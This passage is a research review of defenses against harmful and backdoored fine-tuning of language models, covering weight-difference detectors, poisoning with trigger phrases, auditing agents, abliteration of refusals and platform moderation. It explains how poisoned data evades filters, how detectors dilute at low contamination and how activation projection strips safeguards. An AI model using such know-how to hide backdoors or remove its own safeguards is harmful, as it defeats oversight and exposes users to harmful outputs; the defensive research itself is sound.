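The fixed constraint, which doesn't depend on a risk estimate, already removes most of the damage. The extra gain from adapting is hard to trust. For the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive constraint's ASR is exactly 4.00 points below the fixed constraint's in 14 of 15 comparisons. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, and the preprint doesn't explain it.

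Goel and colleagues' test on purely harmful data is even weaker evidence about the judges. Both judges produced nearly the same ASR for all five models (3.1% and 3.3% for Phi, and 10.1% and 10.2% for Qwen2.5-3B), and Goel and colleagues credit the penalty rather than the choice of judge. A constant β of 0.9 gave 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, so a judge that marked every batch as dangerous would have done as well. The training and test requests also seem to be the same 300 from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. If so, the penalty was holding the model to its original answers on the requests used to test it.

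Shuffling the judge's scores among the batches of a mixed dataset would show what the judge contributes. The average penalty would stay the same, so any rise in ASR or fall in task performance would measure how much the method depends on identifying the right batches.

### Protection without separation

Other defenses don't try to identify harmful examples. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that the harmful and benign examples in a customer's dataset can't be separated, so they monitor attention heads instead. Many heads give a large share of their attention to a single "sink" token, usually the first. For each head, they measure how much attention the sink receives on known harmful answers and subtract the amount it receives on refusals of harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they penalize every head where the difference is positive.

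They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-14B, and report an average harm score 7.88 points lower than SafeGrad's, with comparable task accuracy. SafeGrad must therefore have averaged at least 7.9% in their tests, about twice what Yi and colleagues measured, though the models and the judge differed. The number of heads with a positive difference rises with contamination, from 553 at 0% to 580 at 50% in one series of runs with Lisa. Liu and colleagues use this as evidence for their penalty, but a change of 27 heads would be a weak signal for an auditor to rely on.

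The difference between protecting a model and recognizing harmful data is clearest when the training data contains no harmful requests. When Goel and colleagues trained on GSM8K alone, Phi's ASR rose from 1.4% to 29.0% with ordinary training and to 19.0% with the adaptive penalty. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods gave 14.0% and 13.3%. The penalty helped Llama-3.1-8B much more, with an ASR of 12.3% with ordinary training and 2.7% with the penalty, perhaps because β never falls below 0.1 and even a weak penalty was enough. On "obedient agent" data, Qwen2.5-7B started at 3.4% and reached 22.8% with ordinary training and 16.0% with the adaptive penalty.

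Goel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger phrase. With the trigger, the attack success rate on the Llama and Qwen models was 90% to 95% after ordinary training and 4% to 18% with the adaptive penalty. After training, TRACE rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones, but during training a judge can still detect the harmful request in every poisoned example.

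## Detection when harmful examples are a small share of the data

A weight difference is the sum of every update in a training run, so harmful examples contribute less to it as their share of the data falls. The damage to the model's safety doesn't necessarily shrink as fast. Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into Alpaca and found that a contamination rate of 1% was enough to remove most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

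*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a slower rise in harmfulness. It used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly school maths problems. The model's harmful score (lower is safer) was 2.2 with no harmful data, 16.2 when 10% of the examples were harmful, 57.3 at 30% and 71.3 at 50%. Accuracy on the task fell only from 41.1% to 37.1%. The two studies used different benign data, training settings and judges, which may explain why 1% was enough in one and 10% did modest damage in the other.

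### TRACE with one to ten harmful examples

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE, which compares a weight difference with those of known harmful and benign runs, on models trained on 100 examples each. At 1% contamination, the training data contained one harmful example, which the model saw about 16 times in 100 training steps. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four base models. For comparison, it includes the size of the weight update and the rebuilt version of CANARY, which measures changes in hidden states.

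| Contamination rate | TRACE, harmful vs benign models | TRACE, trained to comply vs trained to refuse | Update size, harmful vs benign | CANARY, harmful vs benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.500 | 0.548 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.605 | 0.650 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.768 |

TRACE is clearly the best of the three, and the average length of the training answers doesn't explain its success. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70 when 5% of the examples were harmful. But the results get much worse as the harmful share falls from 5% to 1%. If the scores of harmful and benign models followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign models would catch about 91% of harmful ones at a 5% share, 18% at 2% and 7% at 1%.

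The experiment is too small to check such a threshold. Each base model had only ten benign models at these rates, and even if none of the ten crossed a threshold, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights also gave an AUROC of 1.000 at 5% contamination, but with only three runs at each contamination rate. Random scores would rank three harmful and three benign runs perfectly one time in 20.

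Bao and colleagues then tested 10,000 examples per model, still using the references they had built from sets of 64. They replaced 0.5% to 10% of a filtered Tulu 3 mixture (50 to 1,000 examples) with harmful examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the result for one epoch, three times at each rate. The score's correlation with the contamination rate was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen. The Qwen figure is slightly odd, because ties should cap the correlation at 0.988.

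The same test matched each model trained on 1% or 5% harmful examples to a model trained to refuse the same requests. The harmful model scored higher in all 12 pairs.

| Base model and contamination rate | Average gap in TRACE score | Average gap in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1% | 0.257 | 38 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | 0.462 | 52 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1% | 0.064 | 12 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 5% | 0.226 | 21 points |

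When the share of harmful data fell by 80%, from 5% to 1%, Llama's gap shrank by only 44% and Qwen's by 72%. The gap shrinks more slowly than the share of harmful data, at least in this range. Bao and colleagues give no AUROC at this scale for the harder comparison between lightly contaminated models and ordinary benign ones.

### Share or number

In a dataset of fixed size, raising the contamination rate also raises the number of harmful examples, so either could be driving the score. Bao and colleagues separated the two by training models on 50, 100 or 200 examples at several contamination rates, always for 100 steps. Ten harmful examples make up 20% of a set of 50 but only 10% of a set of 100. If only the number matters, models trained on these two sets should score the same. If the share matters, the model trained on the smaller set should score higher.

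The first kind of model scored higher every time. When the rate of harmful examples stayed the same and the dataset grew fourfold, the score changed by only 0.009 to 0.016 on average. The rate alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores (R² on held-out runs), compared with 61% to 76% for the number of harmful examples. Together they explained 95% to 98%.

However, the fixed number of steps limits what this control can show. A run of 100 steps in batches of 16 includes 1,600 example views, whatever the size of the dataset. Ten harmful examples account for about 320 of those views in a dataset of 50 and about 160 in a dataset of 100. The total number of harmful views is therefore proportional to the contamination rate, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It shows only that the number of *different* harmful examples matters less. Training for a fixed number of epochs would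 separate them, because harmful views would then grow with the dataset at a given rate. The 10,000-example runs did last one epoch, so a 1% rate meant 100 harmful views instead of about 16, which may be why the trace persisted there.

### A near-constant number of harmful examples

The damage from harmful examples seems to depend on their number rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used more training data for larger models. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behavior, but 100 weren't. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

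The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the same kind of request without one. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the backdoor worked, which depended mainly on the number of examples with the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, behaved the same way. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned without the poisoned data.

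Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. They base this on a pretraining experiment in which putting more poisoned examples into each batch raised the number of examples required. If that is right, the damage depends on the number of harmful steps, while TRACE's score depends on their share of all steps. Adding benign data to a one-epoch run leaves the number of harmful steps unchanged but reduces their share.

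Suppose 250 harmful examples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset. The table shows what happens as the amount of benign data grows. The last two columns are for a hypothetical filter that checks each example separately, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones.

| Examples in the dataset | Contamination rate | Benign examples flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
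|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 48 | 83% |
| 25,000 | 1% | 248 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 998 | 18% |
| 939,343 (the size of Tulu 3) | 0.027% | 9,391 | 2% |

At 5,000 examples, the contamination rate is in the range where TRACE worked almost perfectly on small datasets. At 25,000, it falls to the rate where TRACE struggled, and the rates in the last two rows are lower than any Bao and colleagues tested. The filter doesn't lose sensitivity as the dataset grows, because it reads each example by itself, but false flags come to far outnumber correct ones. A provider could still remove all 9,600 flagged examples from the largest dataset, since that would lose only 1% of the data, but the flags would be weak evidence for accusing a customer.

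Some filters remove far more than 1% of clean examples. *GradSentry* (2026), which looks for poisoned examples in the structure of their gradients, compares its filter with two others that cluster examples. On datasets with no poisoned examples, one of these kept only 52% of a question-answering set and the other kept 57% of another. Clustering can always produce an unusual-looking group, whether or not that group is harmful.

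The table also applies a finding about backdoors to harmful data in general. Ordinary harmful data may be easier to dilute than backdoor data. In the maths experiment above, 100 harmful examples among 1,000 produced a harmful score of only 16.2. In 2023, 100 harmful examples alone gave Llama-2 a harmfulness rate of 80%, though the two experiments used different models and judges. TRACE tends to rank backdoored models below clean ones, which is a more basic problem than dilution. Its AUROC was already 0.25 at contamination rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, although the trigger hardly worked at 1% and did not work in all four models until 5%.

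Behavioral tests also work poorly when harmful examples are a small share of the data. The lowest share at which Parekh got harmful answers was 7.5%, and even then only about 4 of 30 prompts produced them.

### Auditing agents

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can combine several signals. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave a Claude Sonnet 4 agent access to a customer's dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent chooses how to investigate and then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider blocks jobs that score above a threshold it sets.

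One study fine-tuned OpenAI models using eight published attacks and five benign datasets, and ran more than 1,400 audits. The attacks included the "obedient agent" data, insecure code with and without a trigger, two datasets with encoded text, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the 1% dataset, it flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the adversarial ones.

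Harmful examples that make up a small share of the data are hard to detect for an agent that reads examples one at a time, as the 1% dataset shows. An average audit with simple tools lasted about 24 turns. If the agent read one random example per turn, its chance of seeing at least one adversarial example would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. It would need to read about 300 examples for a 95% chance, and about 3,000 if the rate were 0.1%. Egler and colleagues therefore gave the agent a summary tool, in which a cheaper model reads the whole dataset in blocks of 100 and copies out anything suspicious. With this tool, the agent could detect the 1% dataset, which it had mostly missed before.

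The table gives the share of audits of harmful models that the agent flagged at two false positive rates. Each set of tools had 160 of those audits and 100 audits of benign models.

| Tools the agent had | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard harmful-request test | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
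| Dataset, questions, and a harmful-request test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Reading the data was the most useful single tool because it gave the agent ideas about what to test. In the adapted test, the agent could copy a system prompt or trigger from the dataset and check whether it broke the model's refusals. Models that looked safe on the standard test often failed the adapted one.

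The headline result of 56.2% is fragile because, with 100 benign audits, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, so a single unusual audit can determine the threshold. This is probably why adding summaries cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2% and adding code raised it to 56.2%, even though the AUROC was the same in the last two rows. Detection at 5% false positives was steadier, between 57.6% and 60.1% for the last three sets of tools.

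Many of the false alarms came from real weaknesses. After training on Alpaca, the agent got the model to list ways to destroy property, which the original model had refused to do. A model trained on text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse, though its answers weren't very useful. But the agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues counted all of these models as benign, so a correct warning about weakened refusals lowers the agent's measured accuracy. They also point out that a strong enough agent can jailbreak a harmless model. As agents improve, they may find more failures in benign models as well as in harmful ones, unless they are asked to compare each failure with what ordinary fine-tuning does.

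Combining audits raised detection with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A second agent read the reports of ten separate audits and then investigated for itself, using only the dataset and questions to the models. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so ten or eleven audits would add less than a tenth to the cost. Newer models may well do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which did somewhat better than OpenAI's o3 with the same tools (20.3% against 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate).

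### Why most flags would be wrong

A provider acts on flags, so it needs to know how many of them are correct. This depends on π, the share of jobs that are harmful, as well as on the detector:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its detector matches the agent's best result, it would flag 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so about 5% of flags would be correct. If 1 job in 100 is harmful, it would flag 562 of the 1,000 harmful jobs and 990 of the 99,000 benign ones, and about 36% of flags would be correct.

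Even if an agent caught every harmful job at the same false positive rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct when 1 job in 1,000 is harmful. For half of its flags to be correct at a 56.2% detection rate, it could wrongly flag only about 1 benign job in 1,800. Showing that it met this limit would take about 5,300 benign jobs with no false alarms.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because one false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. If the true rate were 5% and 1 job in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of flags would be correct. The 100 audits also cover just five benign datasets, several of which Egler and colleagues chose because they were difficult. Ordinary customers' data could produce fewer false alarms, or different ones.

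Auditing every flagged job a second time would help less than it would if the errors were independent, because the agent is likely to misread the same protein data in the same way twice. With independent errors, two audits in a row would cut false positives to 0.01%, and about 76% of the remaining flags would be correct at 1 harmful job in 1,000, though detection would fall to 32%. Someone would have to review the flagged jobs by another method, perhaps a weight-based score such as TRACE, which could make different mistakes. Nobody has yet measured how much the errors of the two methods overlap.

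The same arithmetic applies to monitors that run while people use a model. Zhong and Raghunathan report false positive rates below 1% per request for WeightWatch. A rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 false alarms in a million requests, so a provider would need to use the alarms to trigger a minor step, such as a second automatic check, rather than to block accounts.

### Attackers who know the detector

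An attacker who knows which check a provider uses can often build data that passes it. Detection rates on published attacks are therefore upper estimates of the rates against someone trying to avoid detection.

Few researchers have tested this directly. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They give no detection rates for these attempts. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) is more systematic and studies training data that hides harmful content in a code. It trains a classifier on the hidden states of models fine-tuned on some codes, then tests it on related codes and on an entirely different family. It reports both average and worst-case performance. The worst case is the better guide here because an attacker would choose whichever method works best. The test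 measures how well the classifier handles unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who could query the classifier would be a harder test.

Another approach doesn't inspect the fine-tuning data. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In nine models trained to respond to coded harmful requests, one of the adapter's five best guesses named the hidden behavior in 57.8% of attempts, and it succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's own training included neither coded text nor fine-tuning meant to remove refusals, so the result is some evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks. All nine models were compromised, so the test didn't measure false alarms. A provider would have to run the adapter on many benign models before using the base-rate calculation to estimate how likely a flagged model is to be harmful.

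## Who can act on a signature once weights are public

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has all the evidence it needs to look for any signature. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them elsewhere, and parties who later encounter the resulting model have only part of that evidence. The table shows what each party usually has and what it can do if a check raises a flag.

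| Party | Training data and gradients | Base and fine-tuned weights | Running model | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning service | yes | yes | yes | reject the job, constrain the training, withhold the model |
| Original developer after an open release | no | only for published derivatives | only for published derivatives | enforce the licence |
| Model-sharing site | only data that the uploader shares | usually | yes, at a computing cost | label, restrict or remove the upload |
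| Cloud host that rents out machines | on its hardware, but normally off limits | the same | the same | suspend the customer after a complaint |
| Cloud host that serves models through an API | rarely | usually | yes | stop serving the model, filter its answers |
| Company deploying someone else's fine-tune | rarely | usually | yes | choose another model, monitor it or repair it |
| Regulator or outside auditor | only if someone hands them over | public models, or on request | the same | publish findings, or impose duties where the law allows |

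Only the fine-tuning service can routinely use data and gradient scores, although a model-sharing site could compute them when an uploader links the dataset. A sharing site, a deploying company or an auditor can download the base and fine-tuned weights and apply TRACE. With enough computing power, they can also use CANARY and the other activation methods.

### Fine-tuning in private

The table leaves out the person who does the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it at home has the data, the gradients and the weights from before and after training. They don't have to share any of this, so even a perfect detector would have nothing to examine.

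People can now easily remove a model's refusals at home. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a tool called Heretic can abliterate a model (edit out its refusals) in a few minutes from two lines of instructions. The head of an AI security company said a suitable laptop costs about $400. The model then runs on the user's own computer, where the original developer can't see what people ask it.

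A signature becomes useful when someone uploads, hosts or sells a checkpoint, which happens often. Zhong and Raghunathan report that by July 2025 Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of these are presumably ordinary adaptations, but the number of abliterated models on the site rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 model repositories and tested 20 models with modified safety behavior. The modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. The top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so checking a small number of accounts could cover most downloads, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

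### What the original developer can do

Most of the original developer's options come before release. It can try to train the model so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning, as PATCHER does, a method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total weight change, δ. It then trains the original model on safe answers with the loss

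$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the loss on safe answers after the simulated attack, and the second is the loss before it. If α is 0.5 and the two losses are 1.4 and 0.2, the total is 0.8. The attacked weights contribute 0.7 of that, so training mostly works on keeping the model safe after the attack. Simulating a new attack for every update would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses each δ for several updates.

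The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the ASR after an attacker fine-tuned the model on one of three harmful datasets, first for a version given ordinary supervised training and then for one trained with PATCHER. AdvBench, like HEx-PHI, is a set of harmful requests.

| Attacker's dataset | AdvBench, ordinary → PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary → PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% → 18.2% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
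| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

The paper's headline reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% all come from attacks with BeaverTails, the dataset against which PATCHER did best. When the attack used Toxic-DPO, PATCHER barely helped on AdvBench. It is still an improvement over three earlier defenses, which did worse than ordinary training in 23 of 27 comparisons. PATCHER makes an attack less effective, but an attacker with the weights can try other datasets until one works.

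After release, the developer's main tool is the licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which covers Mistral-7B and many Qwen models, let anyone change and redistribute a model as long as they mark the files they changed, so the developer has no contractual grounds to object to a version without refusals. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 is stricter and forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures. A signature in a public derivative could support a claim that someone broke that rule, but it wouldn't settle the claim, because refusals can also weaken by accident. Ending a licence also doesn't delete existing copies.

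### Hugging Face's scans and rules

Most of these handovers could be checked on Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets according to Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site already runs every file through a malware scanner each time someone saves a change, and warns visitors if a file is unsafe. It also scans for leaked passwords and for harmful code in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens it. Its documentation lists further scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. The title of one Protect AI update, *4M Models Scanned*, gives an idea of the scale.

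All of these scans look for dangerous files, and none tests how a model answers. A model that has lost its refusals is still an ordinary file of numbers, so it can pass all of them.

Hugging Face's written rules cover more than its scans do. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an August 2026 archived copy of a policy dated April 2025, requires uploaders to minimize the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also judge machine-learning content case by case if it fits no listed category.

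Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. He counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose uploader advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber work. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company didn't answer questions about why it removed one such model and left others.

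Uploaders openly label models without refusals in their names and tags, so nobody needs a weight detector to find them. Hugging Face has to decide whether such a model counts as "designed" for attacks. Weight differences can't show a model's purpose, though they may show how someone changed it.

Rules also need someone to enforce them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page says that moderation starts when a user reports a repository, which opens a public discussion. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit in which the non-profit AI Forensics asked nine popular image-editing apps on the site to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied, although the site's policies prohibit non-consensual sexual images. Only 3% of the apps in the audit moderated their output at all. These were image tools rather than language models,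 but the case suggests that a written ban has limited effect if nobody checks uploads against it.

For models that carry no such label, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't use the weights. It builds a graph that links models and datasets when one was copied, compressed, merged or trained from another. Starting from a few models with known labels, a neural network spreads the labels along the links. For example, Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 is probably uncensored because it starts from a base model with no moderation and uses data from which somebody had removed alignment content. A site could run this check with little computation on the descriptions it already stores, but an uploader who wanted to hide something could leave out the dataset. Weights are harder to leave out, although the uploader can still name the wrong base model.

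Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could make checks at upload more or less likely. The deal still needed regulatory approval in September, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, which quotes Huang as promising improvements to safety and model evaluation. Huang also committed the site to supporting open models from every model builder. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that both companies signed a letter in July calling for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions on open weights. A check at upload would arguably be a targeted safeguard. But Nvidia sells the hardware used to train and run open models, so it also has a commercial reason to keep uploading easy.

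### Companies that deploy or serve someone else's model

A company about to deploy a stranger's fine-tune has the strongest reason to check it, and it usually has what it needs. It should get the base model from the original developer instead of trusting the one the uploader names. If no base is available, it could still try WeightWatch. Zhong and Raghunathan also ran WeightWatch's decomposition on the fine-tuned weights alone. This version detected the trained-in behavior perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others.

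A flag during use doesn't have to mean throwing the model away. When a request pushes a hidden state a outside the normal range along a direction u, WeightWatch can remove that component before the next layer:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the component of a = (3, 1) along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). The model then continues without whatever fine-tuning had added along that direction. Attackers can use the same technique. When Zhong and Raghunathan used it on a model trained to block harmful content, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of requests. Publishing better tools for reading weight differences will therefore help some people remove safeguards.

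Paul suggests combining a weight check when someone uploads an adapter with an activation check while people use the model. He expects the checks to miss different cases because their directions were almost perpendicular (cosine at most about 0.098). That doesn't establish that their errors are independent. The two could fail together on a model made by a method new to both, as his classifier did on steered adapters.

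Some companies want a model without refusals, for security testing for instance, and may use abliteration to get one. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used 21,600 decisions under uncertainty to test several model families for side effects, and concluded that the edit can change more than refusals. A company that adopts such a model should therefore repeat its ordinary tests instead of relying on the original model's results.

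Other companies sell access to modified models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a service that offers versions of GLM-5.3 and other open models through a browser or an API. The service holds the weights and runs the models, so it could apply any weight or activation check, but its customers pay for models that don't refuse. Access controls would matter more here. The service offers a moderation layer that customers can set up themselves, but it hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks when it launched. A detector would be more useful to a general host that serves thousands of models from a hub, because the host may not know which ones have lost their refusals.

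### The legal position of modifiers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A modifier who exceeds that threshold takes on duties only for the modification.

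Harmful fine-tuning falls far below the threshold of one third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of 400 tokens for five epochs processes 200,000 tokens and takes about 10¹⁶ operations, roughly 25 million times fewer than the threshold. The test measures the size of the change, and a very small change can remove refusals. The test is only indicative, so a regulator could in principle argue that removing refusals significantly changes systemic risk, but the guidelines give the modifier little reason to expect this. Other parts of the Act may still apply to a system built on the modified model.

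The EU's Digital Services Act also bars member states and the Commission from imposing a general duty on hosts, including sharing sites, to monitor everything they store. A site can still choose to scan uploads, and it must deal with any illegal content it learns of.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the order, proposes that developers also test how well a model resists abliteration before publishing its weights, and that some duties extend to the companies that serve models to users. The test would examine the original model. Extending duties to serving companies would reach derivatives more directly, since those companies would have to answer for whichever version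 they run.

### Should sites screen uploads?

Sharing sites are a practical place to screen modified models because they are among the few places where someone other than the modifier handles the files. Hugging Face already scans files whenever they change, and a weight comparison doesn't require running the model. The reference runs that TRACE needs could also be reused across many uploads. A full set of 48 short runs on Llama-2 7B would cover more than 3,000 fine-tunes, or about one run for every 60 models. Rarely used base models would need much more compute per upload, so a site would probably start with the popular ones.

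Wide distribution of models without safeguards also matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that making such models available to everyone is a different matter. The potential harm grows as open models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with all harmful requests after researchers removed its restrictions.

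The simplest objection is that people will go elsewhere. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organized to save them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, is already working to keep his tool available in case sites take down abliterated models. Uploaders could also publish only the instructions for making a model, which users would then run at home.

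Screening would also burden people with good reasons to change a model. At a false positive rate of 1%, scanning 3 million models would wrongly flag about 30,000, more than four times the number tagged as having no refusals. Some models with refusals deliberately removed have legitimate uses too. Security researchers use them to reproduce attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* reports that in July 2026, safety guardrails hindered Hugging Face's response to a break-in by an AI agent, and the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 succeeded where leading American models had failed. Weidmann argues more broadly that a few large companies shouldn't decide what a model may answer.

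Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person downloading the model knows what it is. Someone looking for an uncensored model can choose from thousands of labelled ones, so they would learn nothing from a detector, and a ban would mostly slow them down. A clinic that downloads a medical assistant with weakened refusals or a hidden backdoor would want to know, and has no reason to help the uploader avoid the check. A warning next to the file would give the clinic most of the protection that removal would, and a mistaken warning would do much less harm than a mistaken removal. An uploader who thought the warning was wrong could publish the training data so that anyone could check the examples.
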